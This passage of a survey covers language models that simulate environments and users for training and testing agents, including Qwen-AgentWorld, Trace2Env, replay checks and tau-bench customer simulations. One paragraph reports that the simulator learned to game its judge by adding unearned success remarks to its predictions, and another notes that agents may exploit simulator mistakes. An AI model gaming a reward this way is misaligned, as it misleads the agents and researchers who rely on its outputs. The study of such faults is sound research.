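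Zhou and colleagues then tried to improve the separate agents by training GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 scripted scenes. Its dialogue became as natural as the scripts. Its rate of completed sales rose to 93%, more likely because the scripted characters tend to agree than because it had learned to negotiate. It barely improved at the task of finding a shared friend. It had learned to name a friend right away, as scripted characters do, but it couldn't see the other agent's list and was only guessing. For example, it asked about Chris and then Demetrius without finding the shared friend.

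Smallville's published design gives each speaker only their own memories, but Zhou and colleagues found that the initial version of the code wrote conversations in script mode. If the two-day simulation ran on that version, one model had access to both sides of the conversation whenever Isabella met someone who had not heard about her party. The news might have spread more slowly if each character had had to decide separately whether to mention the party or ask about it.

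Zhou and colleagues recommend that every study report which mode it used and how much each character could see. They also propose several untested remedies for the weakness of separate agents. The characters could keep a written log of what both sides have established, or periodically stop to write down what they think the other believes. A designer could also give each character limited access to the other's real thoughts, as a substitute for what people pick up from each other. The reminder in *SimpleToM* is a small, favourable test of the second idea, but it used two-sentence stories and supplied the belief at exactly the right moment.

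Two characters with separate prompts aren't fully separate if the same model plays both. Ines and Paul may have no access to each other's secrets and still find each other easy to predict, because the same model determines what each considers a fair price, a likely name or a polite excuse. Running them on different models would show how much of their understanding of each other depends on sharing a model.

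## How a language model plays the environment

Ines and Paul may each have a good idea of what the other knows, but the kitchen's simulator determines what the burning oil does. If the simulator is a language model, it has to infer what each action changes, including changes that neither character can see.

Researchers have measured this ability mostly on computer terminals, websites, phone apps and text games, where they can compare the model's prediction with what the real system returned. They can't do this for an invented town.

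### Predicting an observation without seeing the state

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give one formula for how a real environment responds to an action a, changing its state s and returning an observation o:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

A language world model predicts only the observation:

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | d, hₜ, aₜ)

Here d is a written description of the environment, hₜ is the history, and the hat on o marks a prediction. The model doesn't receive the state as input. During a simulation, its predictions, including any mistakes, become part of the history.

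Long and colleagues use a deleted file to show why playing the environment is hard. An agent at a terminal deletes report.txt, and the terminal prints nothing. If the agent later tries to display the file, it should get an error message. A real computer produces the error because the deletion changed its disk. A language model playing the terminal has only the text of the session, where the file's contents may fill several screens and the deletion is one short line with an empty reply. The model has to infer the effect from the command and still take it into account many turns later.

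An ideal predictor would weigh every state that fits the history:

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = Σ p(s | hₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | s, aₜ)

The sum runs over all possible current states s. After the silent deletion, almost all the probability should go to states without the file, because a failed deletion would normally have printed an error. A language model approximates the result from the text instead of calculating the sum. It may do this well for most commands but still produce output that shows the deleted file as present.

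Some facts about a simulated environment are not settled until an agent checks them. In a simulated terminal, the model makes up a file's contents when the agent first opens it, whereas a file on a real disk already has contents. A second run may produce different contents. The chatbot playing twenty questions had the same problem because it hadn't chosen an object. It is therefore hard to give two agents the same test unless the description fixes the important facts in advance.

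### Where to keep the state

In Smallville, ordinary software held the state and used the language model only to determine particular effects, such as what making an espresso does to the coffee machine. The machine's stored status stays at "brewing" until something changes it. But the software tracks only what its designers created an entry for. If they created none for the water in the tank, Isabella can keep making espresso without running out. Concordia's game master uses a language model to write the events and code to handle quantities such as money.

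The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments that programmers or models write as code from "neural" ones, in which a network generates each response. Code is reliable, but someone has to specify the rules, whereas a network can respond to almost anything. Li and colleagues see much room for improvement in balancing these strengths. They also report that researchers have good ways to check an environment's correctness but have done far less work on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real thing.

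A next-observation predictor has no separate program to track the state. The model receives the description, the history and the action, and writes the reply. It can answer a command that no designer foresaw, but the history is its only record of what is true.

A simulator with explicit state combines the two approaches. A language model works out what an action does, and a program records the change in the state. Trace2Env, built by Long and colleagues, works this way.

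### Next-observation predictors

In an early study, *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on ByteSized32-State-Prediction, a collection of moves from text games and their effects. They found the model impressive but still unreliable as a simulator. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers had not trained it for the task.

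*RLVR-World* (2025) used the same collection to study training. Compared with fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy by 34.7% when an action left the state unchanged, but by only 8.9% when it changed something. Every model did better on the unchanged cases. Overall accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. If 80% of actions change nothing, a program that always copies the old state will score 80%.

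*From Word to World* (2025) reports more encouraging results. With enough training data of the right kind, language models kept a coherent state over long interactions, and agents that used them made safer decisions and learned more efficiently. The gains depended on how complex the environment was, how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered, and how closely the data resembled later situations. A model trained on records of competent agents may therefore do badly when an agent does something foolish, one of the cases people most want to simulate.

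### Qwen-AgentWorld

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team built a predictor on a much larger scale. One model simulates seven domains: software tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. It represents a screen as a text list of its elements. The model has two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

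The training data include more than 10 million recorded interactions. The team ran agents on its own virtual machines, collected public terminal recordings and tool logs, and reused agent runs from earlier model development. Training had three stages.

1. In continual pre-training, the model learned to predict the next observation from these records. It also read material on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software takes some medical knowledge. Many tools merely repeat the request they receive, so the team counted only 5% of the tokens in such echoes towards the training signal.
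2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reason in writing before each prediction. A general reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 queries, and a judge model chose the best. The team kept the 7,094 that scored high enough.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model predicted one observation at a time and received a reward. A judge model's score counted for nine parts of the reward, and automatic checks on part of the data for one.

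The written reasoning can trace hidden state through several steps. In one example, the agent requests data from a web server on its own machine and sends the reply to a program that formats it. The model's reasoning starts from the fact that Node.js, the software the server runs on, is missing, so the server never started. The request therefore fails silently, and the formatter receives nothing and prints a particular error. In another example, the agent requests random numbers from a fixed seed. A computer would return the same numbers every time, but the model can't calculate them, so its output matches the real output only in format.

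During reinforcement learning, the model learned to raise its score without predicting better. It added remarks to its predicted observations, such as that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, and the judge rewarded them. This is a serious fault in a simulator because an agent would treat the remarks as information about the environment. The team countered it by using the automatic checks, which are unaffected by wording, and by instructing the judge to require exact matches wherever the real output is fully determined.

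Training in one domain also improved the model's performance in others. The team applied only the reinforcement-learning stage, using only terminal data, to a Qwen model with no prior world-model training. Its score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 in the terminal domain, from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, and from 20.2 to 32.0 in search. The gains in the other two domains indicate that it learned more than what terminal output looks like.

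### AgentWorldBench and its five scores

Those scores come from AgentWorldBench, a test that the same team built from 2,170 moments in real interactions. Five strong models had worked through tasks from nine established benchmarks, and the team recorded what the real environments returned. The model under test sees the true history and the agent's next action, and predicts the observation. A judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the real observation and gives five scores from 1 to 5:

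- Format: does the output follow the conventions of the domain, such as the layout of a terminal prompt?
- Factuality: are file contents, search results and other facts correct?
- Consistency: does the output agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- Realism: does it behave like the real environment in style, error messages and plausible values?
- Quality: does it include everything important without padding?

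The benchmark rescales these to 0–100 and averages them. For the judge, the contents of a file the agent has just written must match, but the version of software already on the machine need only be plausible, and a timestamp need only be valid. This fits Zhu's point that a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering | Terminal | Search |
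|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 58.71 | 68.49 | 57.73 | 37.82 |
| Its base model, Qwen3.5 397B | 54.74 | 64.44 | 55.30 | 30.81 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 56.39 | 65.63 | 53.96 | 36.69 |
| Its base model, Qwen3.5 35B | 47.73 | 47.58 | 46.13 | 25.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 66.29 | 53.69 | 37.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 64.55 | 57.51 | 29.30 |

The training helped the smaller model most, bringing it close to general models that are probably far larger. The larger version leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point, which is too little to draw conclusions from. Search was the hardest domain for every model, because predicting search results requires facts about a web that keeps changing. Zuo and colleagues also tried two other judge models. The three judges gave quite different absolute scores but ranked the simulators almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, so the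 ranking is more reliable than the scores.

### Trace2Env and its worldbook

Trace2Env is for cases where the original system is out of reach but someone has kept records of past interactions with it. It involves no training. A language model reads the records once and writes a worldbook with four kinds of content:

- schemas, which list the possible actions and the facts worth tracking, such as a terminal's files, installed programs and current folder
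- evidence, which keeps recorded actions along with the exact replies
- abstractions, such as a rule about what an action does under certain conditions
- provenance, which links each rule to the records that support it

The constructor model tests its proposed rules against the records. If an action succeeded in one record and failed in another, comparing them may reveal a condition missing from the rule. Only rules with enough support can change the simulated state directly.

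The worldbook describes how the environment behaves in general and stays fixed. Each new simulation also has its own state, which holds what is true now, and its own memory of earlier turns. The separation matters because a record may show how a terminal displays a file, but it isn't evidence that the same file exists in a new session. If the state has no entry for something, Trace2Env treats it as unknown rather than absent.

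When the agent acts, Trace2Env goes through these steps:

1. A program finds related entries in the worldbook. Its applicability gate labels each one as supporting, uncertain or useful for format only. In a terminal, the label depends on whether the entry involves the same names as the current session. The program hides foreign names in entries that aren't supporting.
2. A language model, the world model agent, reads these entries and can make up to eight further requests, for example to check the state or try out a change on a copy of it.
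3. The world model agent proposes an observation and a list of changes to the state. For the deletion of report.txt, it would propose an empty reply and an entry marking the file as gone.
4. The validation gate applies the changes to a copy of the state. It rejects them if they involve a fact the schema doesn't include, have the wrong type or break a known constraint.
5. If the changes pass, the program saves them, adds the turn to memory and returns the observation.

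The validation gate can catch an impossible change but will pass a false one that is well formed. In the reported experiments, Trace2Env also discarded rejected changes but still returned the proposed observations, so an agent could read about an event that was never recorded in the state.

Long and colleagues tested single predictions in seven environments. Four came from AgentWorldBench, and the others were a diet-tracking service, an online shop and an employee-benefits portal. The table gives the average scores with two underlying models.

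| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction from description and history | 69.51 | 68.71 |
| The same, with five similar recorded turns in the prompt | 73.76 | 73.06 |
| The same, with the worldbook in the prompt | 74.35 | 74.86 |
| Trace2Env without the worldbook | 70.79 | 70.35 |
| Full Trace2Env | 75.94 | 75.75 |

Trace2Env did best on average, but pasting five similar turns into the prompt achieved more than 60% of its improvement. Coverage mattered here too. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the worldbook added 17.86 points on terminal tasks that also appeared in the records, compared with 3.69 on other tasks. With DeepSeek, the gain on other tasks was only 0.61 points, which could be due to chance.

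One terminal case shows how tracking the state can help. An agent installs pandas, a data analysis package, and the installer lists pandas along with any required packages that are not already installed. Trace2Env's state included numpy, which had arrived with an earlier installation, but lacked two other packages that pandas needs. With help from a similar record, Trace2Env correctly predicted all three new packages and their versions. The plain predictor listed only pandas, with the wrong version.

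On average, though, removing state tracking lowered the terminal score by 0.97 points, with a standard error of 0.78. This is weak evidence against keeping a state, since in each test the model is given the true history and makes only one prediction. Trace2Env also costs about 19 cents per terminal prediction, compared with 4 cents for plain prompting. A 30-step run would cost about $5.60 instead of $1.20.

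The overlapping test material allows a rough comparison with Qwen-AgentWorld. Plain GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model on terminals (55.76) and software engineering (65.87). With Trace2Env, it scored higher than that model on both (65.42 and 70.59). Good, well-organised records can evidently make up for a lack of specialised training on these tasks.

### How errors accumulate

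If a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, a run of n steps is free of error with probability pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, about 55% of 30-step runs are free of error (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). At 95%, only about 21% are. For 90% of these runs to be free of error, accuracy per step would have to be about 99.65%.

Independence means that an error is equally likely at every step of every run, whatever happened before. In practice, errors tend to cluster. Suppose a simulator gets 99.5% of steps right in the nine runs out of ten that involve familiar software, and 54.5% right in the tenth, which involves unfamiliar software. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but about 77% of its 30-step runs contain no error. Accuracy can also fall during a run, as more of the state comes to depend on earlier actions. In that case, accuracy measured on short runs overstates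 accuracy on long ones.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the first error. A wrong timestamp may have no consequences, but if the simulator wrongly reports that a file exists, the agent may try to edit, copy and send it, and the simulator has to invent a result each time. These results can all be consistent with one another, so nothing in the transcript looks wrong.

AgentWorldBench scores can't be used in this formula because they are averages of ratings. A score of 58.71 doesn't mean that 58.71% of the predictions were right. The benchmark also gives the model the true history before each prediction, while in a simulation the model has to build on its own mistakes.

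### Replaying actions in the real environment

A judge that scores each observation separately can't tell whether a simulator has recorded the deletion of report.txt. The correct reply to the deletion command is empty, so a simulator that ignored the deletion scores as well as one that recorded it. The difference appears only when the agent asks for the file again.

Averaging can hide errors that the judge detects. On websites, plain GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8 for format and only 37.6 for factuality, and the high format score raised its average to 54.23. The judge also doesn't account for consequences, so an error that ruins the next twenty steps lowers the score no more than one that affects nothing.

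Long and colleagues therefore also used a test from *From Word to World*. An agent works on a task in the simulated environment. A program records the agent's actions, repeats them in order in the real environment, and checks whether they complete the task. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment.

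This test used 100 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 40 from SciWorld, a text game set in a science laboratory.

| Game and simulator | Real environment | Simulation | Replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prediction | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.032 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.914 |
| SciWorld, plain prediction | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.529 |
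| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.706 |

The plain predictor looked best on simulated success rates alone, but its worlds were easier than the real ones because it let actions succeed that should have failed.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table. At turn 17, it typed a command to "put" the box it was carrying on the table. ALFWorld doesn't accept that wording and returns a message that nothing happens, but the plain predictor returned a message that the box was on the table. The agent then picked up another box and put that down too, and the predictor reported success. When the same actions were replayed in ALFWorld, the agent was still holding the earlier box when it reached for the next, and every later step failed.

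Trace2Env returned a message that nothing had happened. The agent checked what it was carrying, and the simulator correctly listed the box. After another failed attempt, the agent asked for help and received a menu with the right command, "move". The agent then completed the task, and the replay also succeeded.

This one rule may explain much of the 3%. Most ALFWorld tasks end with putting an object somewhere, so a simulator that accepts the wrong command for that step will spoil nearly every run, even if it predicts everything else well. The difference between the two simulators on SciWorld may be more typical, though it amounts to only six more successful replays across 40 tasks.

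Replay needs the real environment, so researchers can't use it in the cases Trace2Env is meant for. It also repeats a fixed list of actions, whereas an agent that saw a command fail in the real environment might try another. And a replay can succeed even if many of the simulated observations were wrong, as long as they didn't change what the agent did. Replay works even less well for simulated people. If a researcher said the same lines to a real person, the rest would no longer fit the conversation after one unexpected answer.

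### Training agents in predicted environments

Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that the main obstacle to better agents is now the time and risk involved in acting. Reinforcement learning produced superhuman game players because each attempt was quick and harmless. In machine-learning engineering, however, one attempt can mean training a model for days, and an agent practising on someone's live account could lose their money.

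Slow results also cause a mathematical problem, because by the time the result of an action arrives, training has already changed the policy that chose it. The usual correction multiplies the result by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and this ratio can grow exponentially with the number of updates. If each update raises the ratio by 5%, it exceeds 11 after 50 updates, and a few old results dominate what the agent learns.

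Yang proposes that agents do most of their training in a world model W = (T̂, R̂, Ĝ), where T̂ predicts the effects of actions, R̂ predicts the reward, and Ĝ supplies realistic tasks. The agent would act in the real environment only occasionally, to test what it has learned and to collect data for improving both itself and the world model.

The agent may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, such as the "put" command that always worked. Zuo and colleagues trained agents in environments simulated by the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, then tested them on separate benchmarks. All the agents in this table have 35 billion parameters.

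| Simulated training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday digital chores | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Everyday digital chores | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Software tools, no special instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Software tools, with instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Software tools, no special instructions | MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Software tools, with instructions | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
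| Web search in fictional worlds | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |

For the chores, the team expanded a small set of real interactions into 4,000 simulated environments. The quality of the simulator mattered. When Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, replaced the simulator, the agent reached only 66.7 on Claw-Eval and did not improve on QwenClawBench.

In the tool-use experiments, the simulator's instructions specified the outcome of a successful run and called for difficulties, such as occasional errors or results split across several pages. Without these instructions, training achieved little. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of grounding, meaning that the simulator had too few facts to respond faithfully. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from those facts and how much from the added difficulty.

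The search agents trained in about 1,000 invented worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search, and it is less likely to mistake the simulator's inventions for facts about the real world. The simulator has the answer the agent is looking for and must keep it out of its replies, a problem that also arises when one model writes every character's lines. It was instructed to return snippets that hinted at the answer without giving it.

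The team compared this with training on a live search engine. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained on fictional worlds reached 50.3, while the one trained on the live engine reached 45.6. The first agent went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4.0, and the second went down to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. This is good evidence that skills learned in a predicted environment can carry over to the real web. It is weaker evidence that simulated training is better, since a researcher could also shorten the snippets from a real search engine.

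Learning to predict an environment can improve an agent even if no one uses the predictions as a simulated environment for training. Zuo and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter model extra training only in predicting observations, then tested it as an agent. It improved on all seven benchmarks, for example from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When its reasoning included an explicit forecast of what the environment would do, the forecast was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages. Before the extra training, the model wrongly expected that changing the routing settings would help, and ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject the messages before consulting those settings, and fixed the list of valid recipients instead. The comparison is with the same model before the extra training, so some of the gain may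 come from doing more reinforcement learning rather than from learning to predict observations.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, avoid much of that problem by adding prediction to reinforcement learning that the agent undergoes anyway. Each time the agent acts in its training environment, the environment returns an observation, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes no attempt to predict it. Lu and colleagues train the agent on both:

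loss = L(actions) + λ × L(predictions)

Lu and colleagues set the weight λ to 1 minus the agent's average reward as a share of the maximum, so prediction counts most when the agent is failing. They also change the loss to keep the model from memorising unpredictable text, such as random product codes. The usual loss for a token with predicted probability q is −log q, which has the largest gradient for the tokens the model finds least likely. They use 1 − q instead. For a token with q = 0.01, this reduces the size of the gradient with respect to the token's logit from 0.99 to about 0.01.

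For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, a standard method, success on ALFWorld rose from 70.0% to 77.9%. With GIGPO, a stronger method, it rose from 87.6% to 90.4%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.0 points with GRPO and 1.0 point with GIGPO. The benefit was therefore largest where the agent had the most left to learn, and it required no simulator during or after training.

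## Testing AI agents with simulated users and settings

Developers use simulated settings to test agents as well as train them. Li and colleagues give two reasons for this besides cost and risk. Real systems may contain private data, and nobody can reset them for an identical second attempt. Many jobs also involve another person. A test of a customer-service agent needs a customer, who is usually a simulated user, meaning a language model that plays the person the agent deals with.

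### How τ-bench stages a customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test that many later ones resemble. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent must follow a policy document and can read and change a database through software tools. GPT-4 plays the customer, using an instruction that the agent never sees.

In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to work out both amounts, tell her, and return the bottle because that saves her more.

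At each turn, the model playing Mei receives her instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's dealings with the database. It writes her next message, or a stop signal that ends the conversation. A program then calculates the result:

reward = r(action) × r(output)

The first term is 1 if the database exactly matches the correct outcome, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

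This check is quick and needs no human judge, but it works only if the instruction allows a single outcome. For example, if an instruction names no payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks repeatedly and reworded ambiguous instructions. The check can still pass an agent that broke the rules, such as one that issued the return before Mei confirmed it.

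Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For six successes in eight runs, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2% (0.61⁸), so the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others. The customer's wording changes from run to run, so the simulated user may cause some of the inconsistency.

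In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the simulated user can also operate tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). This resembles a technical support call, where the customer has to try fixes at home.

### The same tasks with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who acted out all 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, up to 77.8% of the time.

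An agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent in the shop and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), one agent's pass rate on the same 60 tasks ranged from 26.7% to 40.0% across four simulators. Results varied less in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), with a standard deviation of about two points across simulators.

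Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the shop tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, according to whether the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of five runs. They then calculated the average error across the levels:

error = Σ wᵢ × |human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ|

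Here wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates differ by less than five points, at 45.2% with human users and an average of 50% with simulated users, but the rates at particular levels are much further apart. The simulated average is 50% because of how the tasks were chosen.

On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of this difference would appear even if the simulator were perfect. An agent with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so a few tasks will look impossible by bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator but 39.0% with people. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks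 with the simulator, so a second set of simulated runs on these tasks should, if anything, have come out above 60%. But each level has only three tasks, and one odd task could account for much of the gap.

The simulated customer was also a better substitute for some people than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, with a calibration error of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with a calibration error of 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

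A simulator can match the human success rate and still be misleading about why the agent fails. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, who more often made the mistake themselves. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares the kinds of failure directly. With a Llama model as the user, the plain simulator came closest to the human success rate of 61%. The paper's own method was the best at reproducing how the agent failed in particular conversations when GPT or Gemini played the user, but with Llama it was only statistically tied with the best.

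It is debatable whether a simulator should copy all of these mistakes, because the participants were paid to act out someone else's wishes. A person playing Mei Davis can forget that she wanted both amounts, but a real customer in her position would be much less likely to forget. Real customers would still make other mistakes, such as phrasing a request vaguely or misreading a question, and an agent has to cope with those.

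### Too polite, too forthcoming and too interested

Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted several habits in the customers' messages. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address, order number and date all at once, where a person might only ask for help with a return. When something goes wrong, simulated customers suggest another approach, while people are more likely to complain. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for the agent. Their counts, which rely on word lists and text patterns, measure how often complaints occurred but not whether an agent's error caused them.

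One habit of a simulated user can change a test result. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) made 50 pairs of simulated drivers. In each pair, one driver volunteered their preferences to a car assistant and the other revealed them only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant satisfied the forthcoming drivers' preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on the model simulating the driver. When the task was to add a breakfast stop, the effect varied between models. No people took part, and Zhu and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test with people.

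A simulated customer with an assigned goal also never has to decide whether they want it. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied real customers who had to make that decision, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, he gave a simulator the real history and the customer's profile and asked it for the customer's next message. A second model rated the simulated message and the real one on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

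The simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for people who went on to buy, and 0.40 higher for people who did not. Among non-buyers, 13.5% of simulated messages expressed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% weighed up the offer, compared with 21.9%. Real non-buyers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers weighed up the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so a developer could easily overrate an agent that pitches hard.

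Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. He concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which people to portray that way.

Chen's figures are good evidence that an ordinary simulated customer is too interested, but weaker evidence that better instructions can't fix this, because some of the remaining difference reflects information the simulator did not have. Suppose two customers have identical profiles and have had identical conversations so far, but one has privately decided to leave. The simulator receives the same text for both, so it produces the same mixture of replies for both. Even if that mixture is exactly right on average, it will be too keen for the customer who leaves and not keen enough for the one who buys.

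Simulated users can seem convincing despite these problems. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and chose the simulated user as the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. For *AppWorld-UL*, reviewers judged only 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong. Both results measure believability, so they can miss differences in how often a behavior occurs. For example, a simulated customer who always gives the order number in the first message is believable in each conversation, even though only some real customers do this.

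The final check can also be wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked the people in their τ-bench study whether the agent had succeeded. The participants said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and no or only partly in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may be pleased with an agent that changed the wrong order, while the program marks only one outcome as correct even if the customer would have accepted another. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same questionnaire, it rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and answered more often that it would use the agent again.

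### Training a model to be the user

Most simulated users are assistant models told to act as customers, which may explain much of their behaviour. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small Llama model to write the user's side of a conversation, including a marker for where the person stopped. They used 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each user wanted.

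The result, UserLM-8b, kept to its role better than the assistants did. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o dropped its role as the user and tried to answer in about 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also rarely ended a conversation. When Naous and colleagues used each model as the user in coding and maths tasks, the assistant being tested scored 74.6% with GPT-4o and 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

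The lower score is not necessarily more accurate, because no people did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also left out more of the necessary information than GPT-4o and often added requirements of its own, such as a name for a function. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 out of 100 on their index of similarity to human users. The best general model scored 76.0, and people compared with one another scored 92.7. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent rather than a customer. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate people than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. Training on general chatbot conversations may also prepare models poorly for tasks such as returning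 a water bottle.

The best evidence for training simulators on real users comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, in which Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users 58% of the time. On an automatic benchmark, giving the role-playing model varied personas helped, but making it larger did not. A larger version of the simulator trained on real users did produce a better assistant. These results show that a simulator trained on real users is useful for training assistants, but it could still be wrong about how often an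 assistant will succeed.

Better instructions may also help. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) improved the description given to the simulator without changing the simulator itself. Their method writes a description of a user from a real conversation, simulates the conversation again, and revises the description where the simulated user behaves differently from the real one. After ten rounds, a judge model's rating of how closely the two matched rose from 3.41 to 6.10 out of 10. The descriptions came from the same conversations the simulator had to reproduce, which makes the task easier, but Mehri and colleagues also report gains on new tasks. Writing such instructions by hand is harder. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall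 score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Comparing these remedies requires a reliable way to score simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested scoring methods by deliberately introducing ten faults into simulated users, such as changing their goal, removing their requirements or telling them to approve broken work. Three existing methods each detected only five or six of the ten faults. The researchers' own method detected all ten, though they had also chosen the faults.

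One fault, cutting conversations short, raised some of the scores even though the simulated users left before checking the work. The undamaged simulator's conversations ran longer than those of real users, so shortening them made their average length more realistic. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions, and no simulator was best at all three of ranking agents, matching users as a group and matching individual users.

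### When a model also invents the tools

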